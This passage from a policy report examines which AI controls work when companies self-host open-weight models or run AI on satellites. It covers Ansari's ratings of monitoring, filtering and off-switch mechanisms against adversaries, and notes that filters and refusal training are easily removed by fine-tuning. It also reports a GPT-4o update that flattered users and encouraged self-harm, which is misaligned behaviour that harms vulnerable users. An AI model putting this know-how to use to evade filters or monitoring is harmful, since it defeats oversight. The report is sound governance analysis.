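An open-weight model that is only a few months behind closed models can still be much less capable if closed models have just improved sharply. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released two months earlier, earned 57%. Kimi K3 then raised the top open-weight score to 32%, according to CAISI.

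It is less clear whether the gap is closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each new type. They took 8.5 months for models that reason at length before they answer, and 4.8 and 6 months for two early leaders among models that work as agents. The paper describes the time as halving with each generation, but these figures fell by less than half. Epoch AI's average lag grew slightly over a similar period, but it measures the distance to the newest closed models, which also keep improving. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 beat it on the tests they chose.

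Most of these figures describe the best open-weight model of any size, which may need more hardware than a company has. According to a Mozilla report covered by Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model was only about three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index as of 1 September 2026. The best one that fits on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 behind. Releases since then, such as Ergo, may have narrowed the gap for a single server.

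Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

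For some risks, the lag matters less than what the model can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Better closed models existed, but an attacker would not have needed them.

### How many companies self-host

Most figures on this subject measure something broader than self-hosting. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a May 2026 survey, run jointly with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these developers, 79% used open models, and 51% of those users ran them in production, or about 40% of the whole sample. These figures include developers who use a model such as GLM-5.2 through another company's online service as well as those who run it on their own hardware.

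Traffic and deployment figures also don't measure what companies run on their own hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for online access to models, were open-weight, but all of that traffic went to hosted services. BriefGlance's *AI's Reality Check* (2026) repeats a finding by the cloud company Runpod that Alibaba's Qwen is the most widely deployed "self-hosted" language model, but Runpod's data come from machines that it rents out.

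Companies that sell equipment or software for private systems publish some of the highest numbers:

- Broadcom's *Private Cloud Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 56% of organisations run inference for real work in a private cloud or plan to. A private cloud is a set of machines reserved for one organisation, which may or may not own them.
- Cisco's *The AI Infrastructure Report* (2026) reports that 60% have moved AI work from the cloud back to their own premises.
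- Cloudian's *2026 Enterprise AI Infrastructure Survey Report* (2026) reports that 93% have moved some AI work back, are doing so or are "actively evaluating" it. A firm that has held a few meetings about the idea could count towards this figure.

Digitpatrox's *Enterprises are flocking to private AI systems* reports that in a 2025 survey by Vespertec, another vendor, 24% of firms ran AI on internal hardware and 70% planned to move models there. The 24% is probably the closest of these figures to actual use, but it could include older kinds of AI, such as software that inspects products on an assembly line. Deloitte's 64% for large US firms included trials as well as actual use. Many large companies seem to have some AI hardware of their own, but it is unknown how many run a strong language model on it.

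Developers in the SlashData survey complained most about the work of running open models, such as deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure, and rarely about the models' quality. Large companies were only slightly more likely to get open models into production. Among professional developers who used open models, the share running them in production rose from 53% at small businesses to 57% at large enterprises. For closed models, it rose from 54% to 73%. SlashData infers that money and expertise alone don't solve these problems.

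### Why companies do it

Confidentiality is the motive that fits the drug maker best. Its chemists' questions could reveal which compounds it is working on, and using its own servers means it doesn't have to trust an outside firm with those questions. Vendor surveys offer some weak support for this. Cloudian lists data control and security as one of three main reasons for on-premises AI, along with predictable costs and fast responses. In Broadcom's survey, 36% of respondents said AI was creating new requirements for data protection, privacy, security and risk management.

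Owning servers saves less money than it may seem to, because the company pays for them whether or not anyone uses them. DeepSeek charges $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, according to CAISI. If each of the drug maker's 2,000 employees generated 50,000 output tokens a day, the bill would be about $350 a day, or $87,000 for 250 working days, plus a charge for input. At the $15 per million that The Merkle gives for Kimi K3, the same output would cost $375,000. Two servers would cost several hundred thousand dollars each, plus electricity and staff, which would be hard to justify at V4 Pro's price but might be worthwhile at Kimi K3's. Agents that work all day use far more tokens than people who ask occasional questions, so a company with many agents has a stronger case for buying servers.

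A third motive is fear of losing access. The June 2026 suspension showed that customers could lose a model within hours because of a dispute they had no part in. A company with its own copy of the weights avoids that risk, though it may still depend on foreign suppliers for new chips and better models. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing open-weight models, makes a similar argument about governments and public institutions that run models on domestic hardware.

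### What remains out of reach

An ordinary company still can't train a leading model, and it has little reason to try. Uptime Institute compares models with business software, which companies buy or download rather than write themselves. The drug maker can fine-tune its model, but for big improvements it must wait until a developer publishes new weights.

The drug maker also can't run very large numbers of agents. With GLM-5.2 loaded at 4 bits, each of its two servers would have about 263 GB of memory left. If each agent needed 5 GB of it, the two servers together could hold just over 100 agents at a time. The true number could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model's design and the length of the tasks. The servers could also support more agents by switching between them while some wait for a web page or a database. At 5 GB per agent, the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster mentioned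 earlier could hold about 130,000 at a time. A leading developer can therefore put thousands of agents to work on a single research problem, while the drug maker can't. But a hundred agents placing orders day and night would still produce more orders than the drug maker's purchasing department could check by hand.

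## Which controls stop working when a company hosts the model itself?

When a company hosts a model itself, some controls are unaffected, others pass to the company, and the rest stop working. The table shows who can exercise each of eight common controls under the five arrangements described earlier. The licence in the top row is the export licence that some chip sales require, not the model's software licence.

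| Control | Online service | Open-weight model, rented machines | Vendor's model on site | Open-weight model, own servers | Developer's own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence at purchase | Covers the service's chips | Covers the provider's chips | Covers the chips on site | Covers the company's chips | Covers the developer's chips |
| Training threshold | Binds the developer | Binds the developer | Binds the developer | Binds the developer | Binds the developer |
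| Customer checks | Developer or reseller | Compute provider | Vendor, at the sale | Chip seller at most | No customer to check |
| Usage monitoring | Developer, across all customers | Customer; provider sees only machine use | Customer; vendor too if the software reports back | Company only | Developer only |
| Output filters | Developer, sometimes also the cloud company | Customer | Vendor may build them in | Company only | Developer only |
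| Suspension | Developer or cloud company | Provider can close the account | Vendor, if the system is connected | Company only | Developer only |
| Recall or update | Developer, for everyone at once | Customer decides | Vendor supplies updates; customer may have to install them | Company decides; no recall | Developer only |
| Logs | Developer or reseller | Customer; provider has billing records | Customer | Company, if it keeps any | Developer only |

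### Controls that never depended on hosting

Export licences and training thresholds still apply when a company hosts the model itself, because they take effect before the company runs anything. If a shipment of chips to Malaysia needs a licence, it needs one regardless of how the buyer later uses them. A developer's duties under the EU's training threshold are the same whether customers use the model online or download it. But the developer can only report incidents it hears about, and it will probably hear less about copies on other companies' machines.

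Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. A model trained below a threshold may therefore match one trained above it if the user runs it with enough compute. An online provider could notice such heavy use because it counts tokens for billing, but when a company runs the model on its own servers, only that company can measure the use.

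### Controls that pass to the company

Online services usually run filters, programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Some services have more than one layer of filtering. According to Ansari, Google checks for suspected child abuse material in images that its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering. Downloaded models come without these filters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that businesses using these two open-weight models will sometimes need extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's online products.

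Because the drug maker's IT department runs the servers, the company could install a filter that its chemists can't turn off. The company itself could still turn it off at any time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as valuable but trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and this training comes with the weights. It seems to offer less protection than an online service does. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports an informal test from May 2025 that compared several models running on a laptop with online services. The laptop models generally wrote election disinformation that most of the online services refused to write, but the unmodified laptop models generally refused requests for violent political content as well.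 The test was small and compared different models, so it can't establish how much of the difference came from the services' filters. Modified models without safeguards also circulate.

The company also becomes responsible for logging, but it may not know that employees are using a model. In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Jayachander Reddy Kandakatla describes employees who download models to their work laptops and use them offline. The security team can't see this use because no data crosses the company's network. If an engineer pastes in code and the model introduces a security flaw, the company may later find the flaw without learning that AI was involved. Kandakatla recommends searching company devices for model files, offering staff a catalogue of approved models and writing rules for logging. The article has no figures on how common the practice is.

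The company decides when to update a model it hosts itself, which some users consider an advantage. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models locally, found that members wanted to avoid silent updates that change how a system behaves. The drug maker might want to avoid them too, since laboratory work is easier to reproduce with a model that never changes. But the model keeps its flaws until someone at the company replaces it.

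### Controls that disappear

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate how a developer loses the ability to recall a model. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

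Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, chemistry and hacking. They concluded that even this copy did not reach the company's "High" risk level. OpenAI knew that if this judgement proved wrong, it could not add protections to copies already released, as it could with an online model.

Sites that distribute models keep a little power. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the popular program llama.cpp, argues that local AI creates new central points, such as the places where users fetch and load models. A distribution site can refuse to offer a model, but copies people already have will still run.

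When a company hosts a model itself, outsiders can no longer suspend its use or recall it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on isolated, classified systems with no relationship with OpenAI and "no usage policy to negotiate". OpenAI does attach a usage policy to these models. Sokhansanj describes cutting off access as the usual penalty for breaking such a policy, but OpenAI can't do this to users who run the models themselves.

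Self-hosting also prevents the developer from comparing customers. A developer that serves thousands of companies can notice the same suspicious pattern in several accounts, but the drug maker can search only its own logs. If a group divided a dangerous project among several companies' servers, each company would see only part of it.

Outsiders may keep more control over a vendor's model on a customer's premises than the customer realises. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) warns that a locally hosted model may still depend on a foreign login service, software that reports back to the vendor, or an outside party that holds its encryption keys. The paper treats these dependencies as weaknesses and advises organisations to list them. But regulators might be able to use them as controls that still work when a company hosts the model itself.

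A leading developer that uses its own model internally has no outside supplier, and some of its oversight may not involve people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight. The document calls for research into whether these AI supervisors are trustworthy and how authorities can learn when an internal deployment crosses a regulatory threshold.

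### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari provides the most detailed survey of controls that work while a model is running, covering 20 mechanisms. Six monitor use, for instance by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Seven verify claims, for instance through attestation, in which a device signs a statement about what it is running. The other seven enforce limits and include filters, caps on the number of requests and off switches.

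To judge whether each mechanism is ready, Ansari used documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, collected in May 2026.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Token counts, account identity, filters, off switches |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Attestation for each model service; classifying work by which of a model's experts it uses |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware-backed certificate for every answer |
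| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

"Deployable now" means only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, often for billing or to prevent abuse. A regulator may still not be able to rely on it. For example, Ansari puts reports of model tests in this group, although outsiders can't independently verify the results.

Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would hold up against someone trying to defeat it. That adversary could be the developer, the deployer that runs the model, the user who sends requests or the fine-tuner who alters the model. Each could have low, medium or high capability, which makes 12 kinds of adversary. Ansari rated every mechanism against each kind as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. The next table counts the adequate ratings, out of a possible 20.

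| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuner | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Developer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Existing controls work best against users with few resources, because providers designed many of them with such users in mind. Against a highly capable deployer, no mechanism is adequate and 17 are inadequate. Attestation, caps on requests and cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions offer partial protection. The low numbers for developers and fine-tuners are partly due to the method, since many of the mechanisms operate only once a model is in use and so don't apply to these roles.

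Ansari uses "highly capable deployer" to mean one with the resources of a state. Most mechanisms fail against such a deployer because it runs its own machines and so avoids the platforms that count, filter and limit requests. The drug maker has far fewer resources than a state, but it avoids those platforms too. In May 2026 Anthropic limited its lowest tier of customers to 50 requests a minute, whereas the drug maker is limited only by the speed of its two servers.

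The nine mechanisms that work against a weak deployer therefore can't simply be applied to the drug maker. Ansari based the ratings on commercial providers and treated local deployment as a limit on their coverage instead of rating it separately. Ansari does say that licensing, account checks and signatures become less effective when a model runs on the user's own machine. Signatures scored highest in the adversary ratings, but they need a provider to sign.

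Fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards built into a model. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or the power to suspend an account, may still work if someone other than the fine-tuner operates them. A company that hosts the model itself can both alter the model and remove the filter.

Tests of a model's abilities rated highest against fine-tuning, because an altered model may score differently from the original. Ansari concedes that this rating may be too generous, since a determined company could skip the test or submit a different model.

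The ratings themselves are one person's judgements, with a small check. A second rater, an engineer who hadn't seen Ansari's ratings, judged the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the others, where the second rater was stricter. Ansari measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

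kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed on 5 of the 7 mechanisms, or 71%, and chance alone would produce about 39% agreement, so kappa is 0.53. Ansari's main figure is 0.74, from a version of the formula that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Ansari chose this version in advance, but with only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the result by about 0.13. The check also covered only readiness. Nobody else rated the mechanisms against the 12 adversaries, so the result for highly capable deployers is less certain than the precise count suggests. The reasoning behind that result is fairly simple, though, because a control that a provider operates can't do much about someone who doesn't use the provider.

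Ansari also considers who could use the mechanisms. Cloud platforms could use ten of them as main levers, more than governments or industry groups could, but none of the ten works well on a model that runs outside any platform. A national regulator has seven main levers, including token counts, filters and off switches. It also has legal authority over companies in its territory, so it could presumably order a self-hosting company to operate some of these controls itself, but it would then need a way to check whether the company had done so.

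### The assumption that AI runs in data centres

Sokhansanj traces the problem to an assumption that lawmakers and researchers often leave unstated, that models will run in data centres, where authorities have at least some view of them. Sokhansanj thinks EU regulators would probably not see a model that someone had adapted from a high-risk foreign system and was running locally.

This diagnosis fits individuals better than companies. To find out what a model on a personal computer is doing, authorities would have to monitor the computer, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights. Regulators may not know about the drug maker's servers, but they know about the company, which has a registered address, financial accounts, employees who may complain and factories that inspectors already visit.

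It is also unclear how much harm local models cause. Sokhansanj admits that the evidence is limited, because misuse of local AI is hard to trace and researchers have mostly studied closed models. Much of the paper's case is therefore extrapolated from AI in general. For instance, many of the disinformation experiments it cites used GPT-3 or older models. One exception is a study of older models that can run locally, which found that their election disinformation was indistinguishable from human writing in more than half of cases. This is evidence of the models' capability, but it doesn't show how often people use them for disinformation.

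*Beyond the Binary* says that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence that they are safe. This warning applies most to harms that are easy to hide, such as small frauds or biased decisions. If authorities can't detect these on private machines, they would receive few reports even if the harms were common. A catastrophe would be much harder to miss, so its absence is at least weak evidence that earlier models didn't make one easy. It is weaker evidence about newer, more capable models.

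### Does the drug maker escape oversight?

When a drug maker hosts an AI model itself, suppliers no longer monitor the company, but its legal duties continue. How much oversight the company loses in practice depends on what it uses the AI for.

Self-hosting weakens controls most in research. If a chemist at a drug maker asked an online service for help with a chemical weapon, a filter might block the request and the supplier might suspend the account. When the drug maker hosts the model itself, stopping the chemist depends on the company's own filter and on whether anyone reads the logs. The company also has a legitimate reason to weaken the filter, since its chemists need to ask about toxic compounds. The laws on dangerous chemicals apply to the company either way.

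Much less changes when the personnel department uses the model to rank job applicants. A supplier's abuse detection is mainly designed to catch misuse such as hacking or weapons development, and is unlikely to detect that a ranking puts older applicants at a disadvantage. The company therefore loses little protection against discrimination by hosting the model itself, and it remains responsible for its hiring decisions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that small models that run locally may fall below regulatory thresholds for training, but that rules about the finished system and how people use it can still apply.

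The purchasing agents fall somewhere in between. An online supplier's cap on requests might slow an agent that keeps placing the same order, and the supplier could cut it off. But the supplier wouldn't know how much solvent the drug maker needs, so it might not recognise the orders as mistakes. The company has to set its own spending limits in both cases. If an agent places an order by mistake, the company can't avoid responsibility just because the software ran on its own server.

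Anthropic promised the government quick notice of serious misuse of its own models, but no supplier can promise that for a model running on the drug maker's servers. An investigation would more likely start with a complaint from a rejected applicant or an employee.

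## What changes when the hardware moves or is in orbit?

An official following up a complaint about the drug maker can at least visit the building that houses its servers. Other companies run AI on hardware with no fixed address, such as cars, robots and satellites. Police can stop a car or a robot in whatever country it is in, but a satellite in orbit isn't in any country.

### Cars and robots

A driverless taxi runs its model on board because braking can't wait for a reply from a distant data centre. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers this way in several American cities. Robot makers are starting to do the same. In 2025 the start-up Figure introduced a model that runs entirely on chips inside a humanoid robot, and Google DeepMind released a version of its robotics model that needs no network connection.

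Much of this hardware falls under safety law that predates the current AI boom. In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. United Nations rules that the EU applies also require manufacturers to track the software versions on their vehicles and check whether an update affects the approval. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but the federal road-safety agency can order recalls and requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. For factory robots, a new EU machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, will require an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning.

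Authorities therefore have records and powers to stop operations that they lack for the drug maker's servers, but the company may still hold the best evidence. In October 2023 a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The state could stop the fleet quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate, but it depended on Cruise's recordings to learn what had happened.

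Product-safety rules mainly deal with physical harm. If the drug maker bought warehouse robots, a safety inspector would check whether they could injure a worker, but probably not whether their cameras were also used to rate how fast each worker moved. Data protection and employment law would cover that.

In October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, suggested using idle Teslas for general AI work. He imagined 100 million cars each supplying about a kilowatt of computing, or 100 gigawatts in total. Customers would own most of the cars, so Tesla would resemble a cloud company with computers in millions of driveways. Vehicle approval would be even less useful here, because an authority that tested how the cars drive would learn nothing about the work they did while parked.

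### What is in orbit and what is planned

A few satellites already run AI models, on a very small scale. Google launched a prototype satellite carrying four of its own AI chips on 1 October 2026. The satellite can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). It answered its first prompt later that month, using an open model. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 in 2025 and trained a language model on it, according to LaRivee and Petit's *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (2026). A Chinese group of 12 satellites has run Alibaba's Qwen3, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

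SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has much larger plans. On 30 January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, for permission to operate up to one million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a network at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres, connected mainly by lasers. Humanity has launched only about 28,000 satellites since 1957 (Wall, *Green light for Starmind*, 2026).

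The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines, but International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) reports that the licence sets four. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. It hopes to launch the first satellite in the third quarter of 2027. Its competitor Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites (*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, 2026) and was still waiting for an answer in late November.

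Most companies that used such a network would rent computing from its owner rather than host AI themselves. The companies hosting their own AI in orbit would be operators that run models on their own satellites. SpaceX could become the largest of these, since it also owns the AI developer xAI.

### Doubts about cost and cooling

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth, by Forethought's estimate. But launching anything costs about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought modelled the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, with $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case:

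| Location | Launch price per kilogram | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | none | $37.6 billion |
| Orbit | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit | $50 | $30.3 billion |

The $100 price assumes that SpaceX can fly both stages of its Starship rocket about ten times each. The company recently caught a returning Starship at the launch pad, but the booster had exploded the day before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Repairs are another problem. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, which would leave 62% working after five years.

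Other estimates are less favourable. *What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives a mildly optimistic estimate for the near future of about three times the cost on the ground. LaRivee and Petit estimate seven to ten times the cost on the ground, though they think SpaceX could more than halve the extra cost by using its existing satellites.

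Cooling is difficult because there is no air or water in space to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate it, at a rate that depends on the area A of the radiating surface and its temperature T in kelvin:

power = A × σ × T⁴, where σ ≈ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸

Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, calculates that a 40-kilowatt satellite with its radiator at 97°C would need about 38 square metres of radiating surface, or a 19-square-metre panel radiating from both sides. SpaceX's design has 110 square metres of double-sided radiators and solar panels that generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. On Forethought's assumptions, radiators of that size would shed roughly 100 kilowatts at 40°C and 170 kilowatts at 80°C. The radiators would have to run hotter than that, or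 the satellite would have to use much less than its peak power most of the time.

Forethought expects cooling to make up only 2 to 5% of the total cost, but the US Government Accountability Office's *Data Centers in Space* (2026) describes cooling at this scale as unproven. Both could be right, since a suitable radiator may be physically possible even though nobody has yet built and flown one.

Van Berkel thinks inference in orbit may be feasible but doubts that training leading models there could compete with training on Earth. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and laser links between satellites carry much less data than the cabling in a data centre. If so, developers would continue to train models on the ground and use satellites mainly for inference.

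### Whose law applies in orbit?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already settles some of the main legal questions about computing in orbit, though JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) argues that such computing escapes the law.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming any part of outer space, so a satellite passing over Germany doesn't enter German territory. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) treats these passes as a source of competing legal claims, which seems to overstate the problem.

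Article VI makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space. It requires the "appropriate" state to authorise these activities and supervise them continually. JURIST assigns this duty to the launching state, but the treaty doesn't define "appropriate", and lawyers commonly take it to include the company's home state.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. The 1975 Registration Convention allows only a launching state to register a satellite, meaning a state that launched it, arranged the launch or supplied the launch site. A satellite owner therefore has less freedom than a shipowner to choose a lenient country, though it could set up a subsidiary in one and have the subsidiary arrange the launch.

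These rules leave gaps. Article VIII covers the object and any crew but does not mention data, and Vale reports that some people want regulators to consider a "digital flag state". The new UN Convention against Cybercrime covers jurisdiction over ships and aircraft, but not satellites. States can be liable for physical damage their satellites cause, but *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) points out that the liability rules were not designed for data breaches or interrupted services.

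None of this stops a state from applying its own laws to a company on its territory.

### A Japanese satellite and German job applicants

Suppose a Japanese recruitment company buys a satellite that an American firm has already launched. The company loads an open-weight model and uses it to rank job applicants for employers in Germany. The satellite stays on the American register, because Japan took no part in the launch and so can't register it.

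The United States has jurisdiction over the satellite, but its space regulators deal with matters such as debris and radio interference and have little reason to examine how the model ranks Germans. Japan has jurisdiction over the company, so it can demand records, question staff and impose fines. Japan probably also has a duty under Article VI to supervise the satellite.

Germany has authority over the employers. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to an employer established in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. A German regulator could require an employer to explain the rankings or order it to stop using the service.

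The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. Sending applications to the Japanese company is a transfer to Japan, which the EU has recognised as protecting personal data adequately. It is less clear whether the satellite's American registration also makes this a transfer to the United States. Lupi and de Sá e Frade raise this question about any satellite registered outside the EU and warn that some of the required safeguards would be hard to apply to automatic processing in orbit.

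If a rejected applicant alleged discrimination, the German regulator would want the model's logs and would have to get them from the employer or the Japanese company, perhaps with help from Japanese authorities. It would face much the same difficulty if the model ran in an office in Osaka, but Japanese officials could enter that office. With a satellite, they would depend on whatever logs the company had sent to the ground. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) proposes tamper-evident logs that would let an auditor trace where the data had been.

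The EU could also use access to its market as leverage. Its draft Space Act would let providers supply "space-based data" in the EU only if the data came from satellites on the EU's register. The draft mainly covers data that satellites collect, such as images, and Vale suggests extending the definition to include data sent up from the ground.

### Is a satellite easier to supervise than a server in an office?

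A court can still subpoena a company whose AI runs in orbit, because the company has offices and bank accounts on Earth. JURIST says that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected" and wrongly adds that they are beyond the reach of any subpoena. Leicht (2026) argues more carefully that the law still applies to the company, but that a government can't send troops to a satellite or cut its power supply. If the company refused to obey, the government might have to choose between shooting down the satellite and hoping that a court order would eventually work.

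But a satellite operator needs far more permission than the drug maker did. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees launches and the FCC licenses radio spectrum, as Tokos (2026) explains in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*. According to Forethought, FAA site approvals limit Starship to 145 launches a year, enough for only about half a gigawatt of computing. Satellites last only about five years, so an operator must keep launching replacements.

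Satellites are also easy to find. US rules that the FCC adopted in July 2026 require operators to share orbital data and file regular safety reports, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul*.

| What an authority may want to do | Satellite | Drug maker's server |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse permission beforehand | Yes, through launch and radio licences | No licence needed for a domestic purchase |
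| Find the hardware | By tracking its orbit | By asking the company or searching its premises |
| Learn what the model is doing | From the operator | From the company |
| Inspect the hardware | Not in practice | Yes, with legal authority to enter |
| Stop it without the owner's help | By blocking its links or destroying it | By disconnecting or seizing it |

A satellite is easier to license and count, but harder to inspect or stop. The SpaceX licence, as New Atlas describes it, covers orbits, debris, backup radio frequencies and deployment deadlines. The FCC cannot tell from those conditions which models run on the satellites or who uses them.

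Radio licences may also give regulators less power than they seem to. SpaceX told the FCC that its data-centre satellites will use radio only when their laser links have a problem, so normally none should be transmitting. The lasers will pass traffic to SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which will send it to stations on the ground. The FCC could restrict those Starlink links, but that could also disrupt internet service for Starlink's customers. Leicht adds that an operator could recover from losing a ground station if it had a backup.

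Having only a few operators makes supervision simpler but also gives those operators power. Tokos notes that Starlink's main rivals already depend on SpaceX for launches. A government that also relied on SpaceX might hesitate to punish it. Governments without launch sites would have fewer options than the US government.

Leicht proposes requiring a remote off switch before the satellites go up, possibly one that also shuts them down if they lose contact with Earth. Leicht warns that whoever controlled such a switch would have enormous power, so governments should decide who may use it, and when, before anyone builds it. They could make the switch a condition of the launch licence, which would be granted while inspectors can still examine the hardware.

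## How can authorities get evidence from a company that holds all of it?

An authority that has licensed a satellite or found a server in an equipment room may still not know what the model on it did. To find out, investigators need the prompts, answers, settings and histories of any agents. If a company uses an online service, US investigators can demand many of these records from the service, sometimes without the company finding out. But if the company hosts the model itself, they have to get the records from the company.

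Authorities can seek the evidence from the company itself, which is the older method. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) points out that when companies ran e-mail on their own servers, prosecutors had to approach them directly with a subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence) or a search warrant. Cloud providers later became a second source of evidence.

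### Demands on a provider

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what US authorities can demand from firms that store or process other people's data. The table summarises its main rules, as set out in the U.S. Code under *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*.

| Legal demand | What investigators must show | What the provider must hand over | Must the government tell the customer? |
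|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an authorised investigation | Name, address, connection times, type of service, means of payment | No |
| Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Other account records, but not content | No |
| Subpoena or court order, with notice | As above | Some stored content | Yes, beforehand, unless the law allows a delay |
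| Warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Content and account records | No |

For an AI service, content would mean prompts and answers. Prosecutors generally get a warrant for content even where the statute requires less. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government had violated the Constitution by taking a man's e-mails from his provider without a warrant.

The Act probably covers AI services, since they process data for customers, but Congress wrote it long before chatbots existed. Its rules on stored content are meant for providers that may access the data only to supply storage or processing. A lawyer could argue that an AI company does more than that when it reads its logs to detect abuse.

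Investigators can also tell a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for a warrant. This could be decisive with an AI service, because OpenAI keeps logs for no more than 30 days by default.

US authorities can get data that a provider stores abroad. Microsoft refused to hand over e-mails that it kept in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court before Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. As the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains, providers must now produce any data they control, wherever it is. A provider can ask a court to cancel a demand for a foreign customer's data if compliance might break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. But a German company can't protect its prompts from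 US prosecutors just by choosing an American service's data centre in Frankfurt. If the company ran the model on its own server and had no American business, US prosecutors would normally have to ask German authorities for help.

### Keeping the customer in the dark

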